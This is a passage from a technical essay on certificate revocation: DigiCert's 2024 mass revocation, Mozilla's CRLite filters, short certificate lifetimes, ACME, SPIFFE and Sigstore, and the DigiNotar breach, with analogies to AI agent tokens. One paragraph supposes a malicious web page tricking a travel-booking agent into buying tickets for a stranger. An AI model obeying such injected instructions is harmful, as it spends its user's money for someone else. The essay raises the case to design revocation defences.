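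One customer, Alegeus Technologies, which runs a payment platform for health benefits, sued to stop the revocation. According to its filing, quoted in the blog post *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), replacing the certificates required work by hundreds of its clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Slides in the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarize its other arguments, which were that revocation would keep people from their healthcare accounts, the mistake was DigiCert's, and a week's delay would do little harm. The slides counter that the Baseline Requirements make customers accept immediate revocation, and that the court did not see all the contract documents.

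About three and a half hours before the deadline, a Utah court issued a temporary restraining order barring DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. The order postponed the change by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

The order protected one customer, but within an hour DigiCert had decided to allow delays for others, with August 3 as the final date. The lawsuit was one reason, but DigiCert had also already been talking to browser makers and to customers who ran critical infrastructure. According to a DigiCert status notice (2024), some of these customers could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting critical services.

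DigiCert meant to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances. So many applied that its staff could not sort the requests, and on August 1 it postponed every revocation to the final date unless the customer had already finished replacing the certificate. DigiCert later wrote that most customers probably would not have qualified. It revoked the last web certificates on August 3, after settling the legal dispute.

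On the evening of July 30, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024). It told customers to replace their certificates and warned that the revocations could temporarily disrupt websites and other services. An update the next morning told customers who could not meet that afternoon's revised deadline to contact DigiCert. CISA mentioned no attacks that exploited the missing underscore.

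DigiCert risked contempt proceedings if it ignored the court and its standing with browser makers if it missed the deadline. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, another CA, partly because of late revocations. Google told DigiCert that it could not grant an exception, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that the delay alone would not lead to sanctions.

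### Why the important certificates are the hardest to revoke

The more that depends on a certificate, the harder it is to revoke on time. A CA can revoke an unused certificate at once. But if hundreds of health plans need a certificate to process payments, customers, courts and government agencies all have reasons to ask for a delay. Yet a thief might also gain more from having that certificate's key. The operator of an AI agent that many teams share could face the same problem.

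Preparation can offset some of this. Zhang and colleagues found that more popular sites were more likely to replace and revoke certificates after Heartbleed, probably because they were better run. A great many sites depended on Cloudflare's certificates, but Cloudflare still replaced them all because it controlled the whole process.

One could also object that the deadlines are too strict. A reader of the blog post about Alegeus asked what risk there was in leaving the company's certificates in place for a few days, since it had plainly authorized them. The question is fair in this case, but a CA that judges its own mistakes has an interest in finding them harmless. Under Mozilla's guidance, quoted in the thread that jaas opened, "we deem this misissuance not to be a security risk" is therefore not an acceptable reason for delay. In the DigiCert thread, a member of Google's root program suggested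 that CAs could avoid some of these disputes if they checked control of a domain by several methods before issuing a certificate, since a flaw in one method might then not require revocation.

### Planning for the next mass revocation

Mozilla changed its policy in 2025 to deal with these delays. Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*, which introduced version 3.0 of the policy, says that some CAs had been unsure whether Mozilla could grant exceptions, and repeats that it does not. Since September 1, 2025, Mozilla has required each CA to do three things:

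1. Tell customers about the revocation deadlines well in advance, and warn them not to use public web certificates on systems that cannot tolerate timely revocation.
2. Write into customer contracts that customers must cooperate in meeting those deadlines.
3. Keep a workable plan for mass revocation.

A CA that revokes late must explain publicly what serious harm to third parties it was trying to avoid, and why the case was exceptionally rare and unavoidable. Its next audit statement must list the delay. Mozilla can remove a CA from its root store for repeated delays without good reason.

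According to Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, a CA's plan should define what counts as a mass revocation, who does what, how the CA will reach customers and which steps can be automated. The CA should set time targets for each stage, test the plan at least once a year and fix any problems the test reveals. A sample plan suggests 100 certificates, or 1% of the CA's active ones, as possible thresholds for a mass revocation.

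The rest of the industry soon adopted the idea. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 CAs voted to require tested plans in the Baseline Requirements, with one abstention and none against. The three software makers that voted, Mozilla, Microsoft and Cisco, also approved. Since December 1, 2025, CAs have had to state publicly that they maintain such a plan. Mozilla announced in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that its own planning rule would match the Forum's from July 2026, and the annual audit now covers it.

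The tests may be less demanding than a real event. In *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of Mozilla's draft policy, one CA objected to revoking customers' working certificates just to test a plan, because its contracts did not allow it. Mozilla's sample plan accepts simulations and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. These could show that a CA needs 20 hours to find the affected certificates, but they are less likely to show how many customers will miss the email or be unable to act on it in time.

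## CRLite: sending every revocation to the browser

Even when a CA revokes certificates on time, browsers still have to find out. Online checks mostly failed because browsers accepted a certificate when they got no answer. Alternatively, the browser's maker can collect revocations and send them to every copy of the browser in advance, so the browser can check a certificate without contacting anyone.

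### Chrome's hand-picked list

Chrome's CRLSets work this way but contain only a small selection of revocations. Documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, describes them mainly as a way to block certificates quickly in an emergency. Google also downloads the CAs' CRLs and adds some of their entries, but does not publish how it chooses them.

In 2015 Liu and colleagues found that CRLSets included only 0.35% of revocations. Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes and accepted only certain reasons for revocation. It also dropped any CRL that had too many entries, so Chrome could ignore a CA's revocations because the CA had revoked so many certificates.

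In 2024 Google began to concentrate on stolen keys, adding certificates that CAs had revoked for "key compromise" to its CRLSets. It said Chrome should block these within 24 to 48 hours. Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI* examined the CRLSet of October 16, 2024, and found that it listed 28,669 certificates, almost the same as the 28,575 that CAs had revoked for key compromise across the web. Key compromise accounted for about 0.3% of all revocations. By Mozilla's count in August 2025, CRLSets held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%.

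A list that short could still be good enough if it contained the dangerous revocations, because many revocations are routine, as when a site replaces a certificate early. But Google can't reliably tell which ones are dangerous. Mozilla points out that about half of all revocations come with no stated reason, and some owners may prefer not to reveal that they lost a key. The reasons that owners do give are often ambiguous.

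### Collecting the certificates and revocations

CRLite avoids the selection problem by including every revocation. James Larisch and five co-authors, all of whom had worked on Liu's study, proposed it in 2017, and Mozilla adapted it for Firefox. Schanck, Mozilla's lead engineer on the project, and Mozilla's *The End-to-End Design of CRLite* (2020) describe the process:

1. A Mozilla server, called the aggregator, reads the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that CAs issue. It stores the issuer, serial number and expiry date of every unexpired certificate.
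2. It downloads the CAs' CRLs, verifies their signatures and works out which of the known certificates the CAs have revoked.
3. It compresses the result into a small file, then looks up every known certificate in the file to make sure that each gives the right answer.
4. Firefox downloads the file, followed by smaller updates that add new revocations.
5. When the user opens a site, Firefox looks up the certificate in its own copy. Neither the CA nor Mozilla learns which site it was.

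Mozilla needed its root program to make the second step work. In December 2019 CRLite covered about 100 million certificates, but some 300 million others had no CRL. Let's Encrypt, for example, published its revocations only through OCSP. Mozilla's *Revocation Reason Codes for TLS Server Certificates* (2022) announced that CAs must enter the addresses of their full CRLs in a shared database. CAs that wanted Firefox to trust them then had to supply the data CRLite needed.

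### Removing a filter's mistakes

The web had more than 900 million valid certificates in November 2024, and CAs had revoked over 8 million of them. A file with one bit per certificate, 1 for revoked and 0 for not, would take about 112 megabytes. CRLite takes much less space because it starts with a filter that makes some mistakes and then corrects them.

The original version used Bloom filters, which are long rows of bits that all start at 0. For each revoked certificate, a hash function picks several positions in the row, and the aggregator sets the bits there to 1. To check a certificate, Firefox computes that certificate's positions and looks at the bits there. If any of them is 0, the certificate is not one of the revoked certificates. If they are all 1, the certificate may be revoked, or the aggregator may have set those bits for other certificates.

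Such a filter never misses a revoked certificate, but it has false positives, and each one would stop a browser user from opening a working site. The designer of a filter usually can't list its false positives in advance, because nobody knows everything that people will look up. But the aggregator has the full list of certificates from the transparency logs, so it can test every unrevoked one and find exactly which ones the filter gets wrong.

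Larisch and colleagues put those certificates in a second filter, the second filter's false positives in a third, and so on until no false positives remained. This worked, but the files grew as the web did. By mid-2024 they averaged 18 megabytes, and a user who turned CRLite on could expect to download about 26 megabytes every ten days. Schanck gives this as one reason Mozilla had never enabled it for everyone.

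Schanck's replacement, called a clubcard, needs only two levels, an idea that Mike Hamburg presented in 2022. Take 900 million certificates, of which 8 million are revoked:

- The first level is a filter with a false-positive rate of 1 in 64. All 8 million revoked certificates pass it, and so do about 14 million of the other 892 million.
- The second level stores one bit for each of these 22 million certificates, which separates the revoked ones from the false positives.

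Neither level has to store the certificates' names. The second level is a row of bits, and a hash function picks a set of positions for each certificate, all within a short stretch of the row. Firefox counts the 1s at those positions. An even count means revoked and an odd count means not revoked. The aggregator finds a row that gives the right answers by solving a large system of linear equations, one for each of the 22 million certificates. (A few equations may turn out to conflict, so the file lists those exceptions separately.)

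The first level works the same way but has six rows. The aggregator chooses them so that every revoked certificate gives an even count in all six. An unrevoked certificate has about a one-half chance of giving an even count in each row, so about one in 64 (2⁶) passes all six. The six rows take about 6 bits per revoked certificate, or 48 million bits. With the second level's 22 million, the total is about 70 million bits, or 8.7 megabytes, plus a little overhead.

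### How small the file can be

There is a limit to how far any method can compress this information. If CAs have revoked r of n certificates, the number of possible sets of revoked certificates is the binomial coefficient C(n, r). A file of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so identifying the right set takes about log₂ C(n, r) bits. When r is much smaller than n, this is approximately

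log₂ C(n, r) ≈ r log₂(n/r) + 1.44r.

With n = 900 million and r = 8 million, n/r is 112.5 and its base-2 logarithm is about 6.81. The bound is therefore 8 million × (6.81 + 1.44), or about 66 million bits (8.3 megabytes), so the two-level design is already close to the bound.

But Mozilla's actual files took up only 6.7 megabytes. They could be smaller than the bound because it assumes that every set of 8 million certificates is equally likely to be the revoked ones, while some CAs actually revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others.

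Suppose one CA issued 100 million of the certificates and revoked 7 million of them, while all the other CAs together issued 800 million and revoked 1 million. Applying the formula to each group separately gives about 4.6 megabytes for the first and 1.4 for the second, a total of 6 megabytes instead of 8.3. The file also has to record how it divides the certificates, but with two groups that takes almost no space. A CA that has revoked nothing adds hardly anything to the file.

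A clubcard therefore splits the certificates by issuer, builds the two levels for each issuer and joins the pieces into one file. On October 31, 2024, Mozilla's aggregator had records of 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. Splitting by issuer reduced the bound from 8.85 megabytes to 6.31 megabytes, and Mozilla's actual file was 7.0 megabytes. Splitting by the hour of expiry as well would lower the bound to 5.17 megabytes, but describing so many small groups would take up some of the space saved.

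How the file is split matters most in a mass revocation. Schanck considered a hypothetical CA with 180 million certificates that normally revokes 0.1% of them, which takes up 0.29 megabytes of the file. If a week-long error affected 14 million certificates and the CA revoked them all, its share would grow to about 10.6 megabytes in a file split only by issuer. Splitting the file by expiry date as well would keep the share at about 0.27 megabytes, because the file could mark whole groups as revoked. If the CA revoked only half of the affected certificates, that share would be 2.24 megabytes, since the file would have to tell the two halves apart. Partial revocation is realistic, as Let's Encrypt had revoked 56% of its affected certificates by the deadline in 2020. In August 2025 Mozilla was still working on better ways to split the file for mass revocations.

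### What it costs and what it misses

Firefox users download an average of about 300 kilobytes of CRLite data a day, through a 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days and updates every 12 hours in between. The roughly 3,000 CRLs with the same revocations total 300 megabytes, so downloading them all daily would take a thousand times as much data. Chrome's CRLSets took about 600 kilobytes a day and covered 1% of the revocations.

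Mozilla could have made the updates more frequent, at a price. Each update is another file that Firefox has to search, so frequent updates also call for frequent new snapshots to keep the number of files down. Schanck estimated the cost of four schedules, using somewhat larger snapshots than those of 2025:

| Time between updates | Time between snapshots | Data per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
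| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

CRLite also made secure connections faster to set up. As its share of Firefox's revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median setup time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Other changes over that period could have contributed, but an earlier experiment with Firefox 130 found a similar effect. Turning CRLite on cut the average setup time from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds, mainly because Firefox sent fewer OCSP queries. Searching each file takes only about 10 microseconds.

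CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks in Firefox Nightly, the test version of the browser. Another 2% came from users who had not downloaded any CRLite data. The remaining 5% involved certificates that the data did not cover, and Schanck thinks most of these were new.

CRLite could give a wrong answer for a new certificate, because the aggregator removes false positives only for certificates in its data. Firefox therefore first checks the signed transparency-log timestamp that comes with a certificate to see whether the aggregator's data should include that certificate. Logs typically have up to 24 hours to publish a new entry, so Firefox leaves a margin of that length. A certificate that a CA issues to the wrong person this morning and revokes at noon will stay outside CRLite's coverage until at least tomorrow. In the Nightly study, Firefox could fall back on OCSP in such cases. The gap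 has mattered more since version 142, when Firefox stopped making OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates.

Still, CRLite defeats the simplest attack on soft-fail. The attacker in the café can't drop the revocation query, because Firefox doesn't send one. Blocking the updates would hide only revocations that Mozilla published after the user's last download.

### The rollout

According to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, Mozilla tried CRLite on some users in Firefox 135 and 136 and enabled it for all desktop users in Firefox 137. Firefox still made some use of OCSP until version 142 in August 2025. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* dates CRLite's production use from then.

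Until a browser has downloaded CRLite's data, it can accept a revoked certificate without anyone noticing, much as it would after a failed OCSP query. In May 2025, a user tested a newly installed copy of Firefox 138 and reported in Mozilla's public tracking thread, *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism*, that it opened a site whose certificate the CA had revoked nine days earlier. Waiting five minutes and restarting the browser did not help. A developer explained that Firefox looks for new data when the computer is idle, so the copy had probably not downloaded any. Once the data arrived, Firefox blocked the site.

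Firefox for Android got CRLite in version 145, on November 11, 2025 (Mozilla, *Firefox for Android Release Notes*, 2025). Before that, it made OCSP queries only for extended validation certificates (Mozilla, *Enable CRLite telemetry-mode on mobile in Nightly*). Phones download a "priority" version of the list instead of the complete one (Mozilla, *Enable CRLite on mobile*). In a briefing to CAs a year earlier, Mozilla (2024) said this version contained mainly revocations whose stated reason is key compromise, cessation of operation or privilege withdrawn. It is larger than Chrome's selection, but it relies on the same stated reasons that Mozilla calls unreliable when it criticizes CRLSets.

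Mozilla now wants to make those reasons more reliable. In *Mozilla News*, a March briefing to the CA/Browser Forum, Wilson (2026) proposed sorting revocations into "security-significant" and "administrative" ones, partly to make CRLite smaller and fresher. The savings could be large. Schanck estimated that a version of CRLite with only key compromises would need less than 5 kilobytes per user per day. But the proposal counts "cessation of operation" as administrative, and Mozilla asks owners to give that reason when they no longer own a domain. A browser that skipped administrative revocations could therefore let a previous owner impersonate the site.

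Mozilla designed CRLite so that other browsers could adopt it, but in 2025 Firefox was the only browser that checked every revocation this way. Being stricter than Chrome is a disadvantage for Firefox, because some sites with revoked certificates open in Chrome but fail in Firefox. Mozilla's *Chrome uses a curated revocation list* describes this as a web compatibility issue.

In April 2026, Geoff Huston tested whether browsers would reject a revoked certificate. He obtained one from Let's Encrypt and revoked it about two and a half hours later. After 48 hours, Firefox 148, Chrome 147 and Safari all still opened the site. In *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, Huston concluded that revocation is a failure and that browsers are very selective about the revocations they store.

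That fits Chrome, but it is not how Mozilla describes CRLite on desktop computers. By then the data should have covered a two-day-old certificate, so Huston's copy of Firefox may not have downloaded the latest update. The test doesn't establish the cause, and a single certificate isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The test does show that a recent version of Firefox can leave a user unprotected two days after a revocation.

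Some of the newest work extends CRLite beyond browsers. Linux programs such as curl, a common tool for fetching web data, have mostly not checked revocation. Ubuntu's *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* announced upki, a tool that lets such programs use Mozilla's CRLite data. Its developers released a beta in June 2026, according to *upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026), and aimed to include the tool by default in Ubuntu 26.10. Canonical serves its own copy of the data, and each computer checks for updates every two hours, according to Ubuntu. Developers of Rust programs can also set a policy, including hard-fail, for certificates that the data doesn't cover.

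### What a tool gateway could supply

A tool gateway could likewise keep a local list of revoked tokens and check each call against it. The airline's gateway would then not have to ask the authorization server about the travel agent's token, so the server would not learn where the agent was shopping.

CRLite relies on a complete public list of certificates to remove its false positives. An authorization server has a record of every token it has issued, so a gateway that accepts tokens from only one server doesn't need a public log. If the server has revoked a few thousand tokens, it can send a plain list, which has no false positives. The problem is harder for a gateway that accepts tokens from hundreds of issuers, because its operator, such as an airline, doesn't have the power over the companies issuing agents' tokens that browser vendors have to require CAs to log their certificates.

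Firefox users also have to trust Mozilla as the aggregator, since it could leave out a revocation or block a working site by mistake. They already trust Mozilla to write their browser and choose their CAs, and outsiders can rebuild the file because the code, the logs and the CRLs are public. Inside a company, the security team could be the aggregator. Between companies, someone would have to take on the job, and the gateways' operators would have to agree to rely on them.

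A gateway should be better than a browser at keeping its list up to date, because it runs on a server that is always on, and its operator can monitor the downloads and refuse calls when the list is too old. Someone still needs to test that the system works. Firefox has a separate pushed list of revoked CA certificates, called OneCRL. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-26957* (2020) records that OneCRL did nothing in the new Firefox for Android before version 83, because the software never started the service that applied it.

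CRLite's delay is harder to accept for agents. A 12-hour wait is a great improvement when a revoked certificate would otherwise work for months, but an agent with a stolen or misused token could make thousands of purchases in that time. A gateway would therefore need to receive new revocations within seconds or minutes, or use tokens that expire almost as quickly. Checking for updates more often helps only if the issuer also publishes them more often.

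## Short-lived certificates and tokens: expiry in place of revocation

A browser needs only a clock to tell that a certificate has expired, so expiry still works when an attacker blocks every query to the CA. If certificates lasted only a few days, a stolen key would soon be useless even if nobody revoked the certificate.

Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues proposed this for the web in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (2012). A site would still pay for a year at a time, but its server would fetch a new certificate every day, each valid for four days. If a fetch failed, the site would have a few days to fix the problem. They chose four days because browsers kept OCSP answers for about that long, so expiry would protect users roughly as fast as revocation did at its best. Mozilla's Gervase Markham made a similar comparison in *Short-lived certs* (2014), reasoning that a bad three-day certificate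 is about as risky as a bad one-year certificate whose thief has saved a "good" OCSP answer valid for three days.

### How the limit fell to 47 days

For years most CAs voted against shorter lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum. *Ballot 153* (2015), on short-lived certificates, got 4 CA votes in favor and 17 against. Let's Encrypt was the only CA to support *Ballot 185* (2017), which would have limited lifetimes, and 24 opposed it. *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) lost by 20 votes to 11. Apple then announced its own limit, and from September 2020 browsers enforced a maximum of 398 days.

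The rules began to favor expiry in 2023, when CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* made OCSP optional and stopped requiring CAs to revoke certificates that last ten days or less. For certificates issued since March 15, 2026, the limit is seven days. In CA/Browser Forum's *Following up*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, one participant asked whether members were ready to leave a stolen key usable for up to ten days, when the existing rules required revocation within 24 hours. A Chrome representative replied that CAs could still revoke these certificates and that the change matched what many browsers already did by default. The point about browsers is fair, but any software that did check for revocations would lose some protection.

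In April 2025 the members agreed to cut the maximum for all public web certificates. The vote on CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) was 25 CAs in favor and none against, with five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. *47 day certificates*, a guide updated in November 2026, and Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, give the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
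|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The ballot also cuts how long a CA can reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. This period adds to the certificate's own lifetime. Under the old rules, someone who sold a domain just after passing the check could get a new certificate 398 days later and use it for another 398, or 796 days in all. From 2029, the maximum will be 57 days.

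The ballot's sponsors argued that a certificate is only known to be accurate on the day the CA issues it, and that relying parties enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocations. The Taiwanese CA TWCA accepted the general case but abstained. According to Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, it objected that cutting the limit from 100 days to 47 was too drastic because nobody could show users how much risk remained at 100 days. It also feared that sites unable to automate renewal would go back to unencrypted connections.

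In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates available to everyone, as McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. These certificates last 160 hours. Site owners have to ask for them, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027, and to 45 in February 2028.

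### Automated renewal

Few people would replace a certificate by hand every month, let alone twice a week. Let's Encrypt and many other CAs therefore use a protocol called ACME, which lets a program on the website's server do the work:

1. The program asks the CA for a certificate for bank.example.
2. The program proves that it controls the domain by putting a random value from the CA on the website or in the domain's DNS records.
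3. The program sends a public key, and the CA signs a certificate for it.
4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

The timing of the last step is easy to get wrong. Many site owners set their servers to renew after 60 days, which suited 90-day certificates. That schedule leaves four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, but a 45-day certificate would expire before the server renewed it. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through the certificate's lifetime. Better still, the program can get the renewal time from the CA through an extension called ACME Renewal Information (ARI). A CA can also use ARI to bring renewals forward before a mass revocation, much as Let's Encrypt proposed after its 2020 incident.

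*Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of common renewal programs with real 64-day certificates. Current versions that support ARI renewed around day 42, but some older setups would have renewed only after the certificate expired.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a thief steals a key t days into the life of a certificate that lasts L days, the thief can use it for the remaining L − t days. This exposure averages L/2 days if the theft is equally likely to happen at any moment. The table compares this exposure with the number of renewals needed if the holder renews after two-thirds of the lifetime.

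| Lifetime | Mean remaining exposure | Time between renewals | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | 265 days | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 60 days | 6 |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 31 days | 12 |
| 6 days | 3 days | 4 days | 91 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | about 158,000 |

The exposure figures are somewhat optimistic. A server that renews on time and deletes its old key holds that key for only the first two-thirds of the certificate's life, so a thief can steal it only during that period. The average theft happens one-third of the way through the certificate's life, and the thief can use the key for the remaining two-thirds, or four days for a six-day certificate.

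The calculation also assumes that each renewal uses a new key. If the server keeps its old key, the thief can copy the new certificate, which the site sends to every visitor, and use it with the stolen key. The prototype by Topalovic and colleagues kept the same key, so it protected users only once the owner had noticed the theft and told the CA to stop issuing certificates.

*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) estimated the benefit of shorter lifetimes by recalculating how long certificates that CAs had revoked for stolen keys would have stayed valid under a lower maximum. A 90-day limit would have cut the total days of exposure by 75%, and a 45-day limit by 90%. These estimates are close to the 77% and 89% cuts we would expect if exposure were proportional to lifetime and the maximum fell from 398 days to 90 or 45.

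However, the absolute numbers were worse than in the simple model. Half of the certificates with stolen keys still had at least 398 days left, because most thefts in the data happened soon after the CA issued the certificate. The 90-day limit would therefore have prevented only about 1% of these cases, although it would have made the rest much shorter.

### The load on issuers

Renewing every four days instead of every 60 means issuing 15 times as many certificates. The real increase would probably be larger, because owners of six-day certificates need to start renewing earlier to leave time to recover from a failure. In *Short-Lived Certificates Are Coming in 2025*, Ristić (2024) expected renewals at least every three days, or 20 times as many certificates, and thought daily renewal would be prudent, which would mean 60 times as many. Certbot, a renewal program that maintains certificates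 for more than 31 million websites, renews halfway through any lifetime under ten days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. It would therefore renew a 160-hour certificate every 80 hours, which means 18 times as many certificates as renewing every 60 days.

Aas also used the factor of 20, and thought Let's Encrypt might one day have to issue 100 million certificates a day (*A Note from our Executive Director*, 2024). Let's Encrypt (2025) reported that by late 2025 it often issued ten million a day, or about 116 a second. Ristić also warned that the volume was already straining the public certificate logs. He doubted that most sites would benefit much, since nobody was likely to attack them.

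Shorter lifetimes help keep revocation lists small, because a revoked certificate has to stay on them only until it expires. Mozilla supported the reductions partly to make CRLite's data smaller.

### Agents and five-minute tokens

For N agents whose tokens last T seconds, an issuer has to produce at least N/T tokens a second. A million agents with five-minute tokens need 1,000,000/300, or about 3,333 a second, which is 288 million a day. If they renew after two-thirds of the lifetime, they need 5,000 a second. IT World Canada reported that Let's Encrypt had upgraded its systems so that it could reissue 200 million certificates in one day in an emergency, which is fewer than these million agents would need every day.

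Issuing a token is less work than issuing a web certificate, because the authorization server doesn't have to check control of a domain or submit anything to a public log. Many companies would also run their own servers, which would spread out the requests. So the volume looks manageable if someone is willing to pay for the capacity.

A bigger problem is that an agent making one call a second can make 300 calls before a five-minute token expires. If the travel agent starts buying the wrong tickets, a five-minute limit may let it buy many more, whereas a limit of one purchase stops it after the first mistake. Tokens for agents should expire after a set number of actions or a set time, whichever comes first.

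A rate limit has a similar effect, since one call a minute for five minutes allows only about five calls. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes an agent certificate that contains start and end times, a maximum rate, and a hash of the agent's list of tools. The certificate stops working if the agent gains or changes a tool. An agent can delegate to other agents, but none of them may have a higher maximum rate than the agent that delegated to it. That rule alone would not prevent an agent from creating ten helpers that together make ten times as many calls.

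Counting actions is also harder than checking the time. Any gateway can read an expiry date by itself, but if a token allows one purchase and works at ten airlines, their gateways have to share a counter, or the agent could buy ten tickets. Sharing a counter brings back the online check, along with its delays, outages and privacy problems. It would be simpler to issue a separate token for each airline, or to require the shared check only for costly actions.

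### SPIFFE and Sigstore

Companies already use credentials that last an hour or less inside their own systems. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running software, such as the many small services that make up a large website. SPIRE is a program that implements it. Evertrust, which sells certificate management software, describes how a service gets its identity:

- The service contacts a SPIRE helper program on the same machine. It doesn't present a password or any other credential.
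- The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up details such as its user account and the exact software image it is running.
- It compares these details with entries that an administrator has registered in advance.
- If they match, a central SPIRE server signs a certificate or token with the service's name. By default, certificates last an hour and tokens five minutes.

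SPIRE issues a new key and certificate when the old certificate is halfway through its life, according to the blog post *workload identity in a hurry* (2026). CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that this design makes stolen keys useful only briefly.

The same method can identify an AI agent. TapPass' *SPIFFE / SPIRE*, a vendor's documentation page, gives an example in which an administrator registers a chatbot and can later shut it out by deleting its entry. The chatbot's current certificate would still be valid for another 30 to 60 minutes. At one call a second, the chatbot could make 1,800 to 3,600 more calls in that time, unless the gateway also checks a list of revoked identities.

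Short lifetimes also make signatures harder to check later, because a user may need to verify a program a year after the developer's certificate expired. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, solves this by recording signatures in a transparency log. The developer signs in with an ordinary online account, and a signing tool creates a new key pair. Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for about ten minutes. The tool signs the program and discards the private key, and the log records the signature. A year later, the user's computer checks the signature, a proof that it is in the log, and a trusted timestamp showing that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

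An attacker has very little time to steal the key, but one who takes over the developer's account can still get certificates in the developer's name. The developer can find those certificates by monitoring the log. Agents' signatures need to be logged in a similar way if they are to serve as evidence. If an airline disputes a purchase six months later, the key that signed the request will have expired on the afternoon of the purchase, so the airline will need a reliable record of when the agent signed.

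### When the issuer is down

A system that relies on expiry needs its issuer to stay available. If Let's Encrypt stopped working, a site with a 90-day certificate that renews on day 60 would have 30 days before visitors saw errors. A site with a six-day certificate would have about three days. Under SPIRE's defaults, a service would have half an hour, and an agent that renews its five-minute token after two-thirds of its life would have 100 seconds. Ristić also expected every site to try to renew at once when a failed CA came back. He proposed having at least three free CAs, each able to serve the whole world, and renewal programs that could switch between them.

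Expiry is less disruptive during an outage than hard-fail OCSP, which would have blocked many sites at once. An authorization server can set token lifetimes according to risk, perhaps a day for searching flights and a minute for buying them. An outage would then stop purchases quickly while the agent kept searching.

Short lifetimes also depend on accurate clocks. Google reported in 2015 that wrong clocks on users' machines caused 20% of one type of connection error. But according to Ristić, Meta saw no noticeable increase in errors when it moved to ten-day certificates in 2023.

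### When nobody stops the renewals

Ma and colleagues call automation "a double-edged sword" because a program that renews certificates without human attention will also renew ones that ought to lapse. Someone who plans to sell a domain would probably not buy another certificate for it by hand, but their server may renew the old one the day before the sale. The estimate of how many cases a shorter lifetime limit would prevent assumes this doesn't happen.

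A long-running agent has the same problem. If a malicious web page tricks the travel agent into buying tickets for a stranger, the agent's software will keep requesting new tokens, and the issuer will keep granting them. SPIRE checks the process again before each renewal, but the check passes because the process is still the one the administrator registered. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, this kind of identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Expiry limits what a thief can do with a copied token, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own tokens.

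To stop that agent, someone has to refuse the next renewal, which is a decision to revoke its authority. The four-day certificates proposed in 2012 also worked this way. The CA removed the site's certificate from its store, and later requests failed. Someone still has to notice the problem and be willing to act, and the pressure that delayed DigiCert's revocations could just as easily lead an issuer to renew again.

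Expiry does make the decision easier to carry out. The issuer only has to change its own records, and a gateway that receives no notice will still refuse the agent once its current token expires. The issuer can also make renewal depend on more than the agent's identity, such as whether the user's grant is still open and how much of the 400 euros is left. If the grant ends on Friday, the agent needs a new one from the user to continue, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

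## Certificate Transparency: public logs of every certificate

Before anyone can revoke a bad certificate or refuse to renew it, somebody has to notice that it exists. In 2011 this was very hard for anyone outside the CA that issued it. That July, DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that browsers trusted worldwide, discovered that an intruder had been issuing certificates in its name. The public found out at the end of August, after someone used one of those certificates to spy on several hundred thousand people.

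### DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in, which the security company Fox-IT investigated for the Dutch government. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached the protected network that held the CA servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar's daily test, which compared issued certificates with office records, had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, they found certificates with no matching records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of July it believed the problem was over, but it had missed a certificate that covered every subdomain of google.com.

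In August an attacker used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 Google users, almost all in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because a trusted CA had signed it. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates, and on August 28 it blocked a user in Iran from reaching Gmail. The user asked about the warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

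Online revocation checks had not helped, because DigiNotar had not yet revoked the certificate. Many of the victims' browsers did query DigiNotar's OCSP responder, and the investigators used the responder's records to count 298,140 affected IP addresses.

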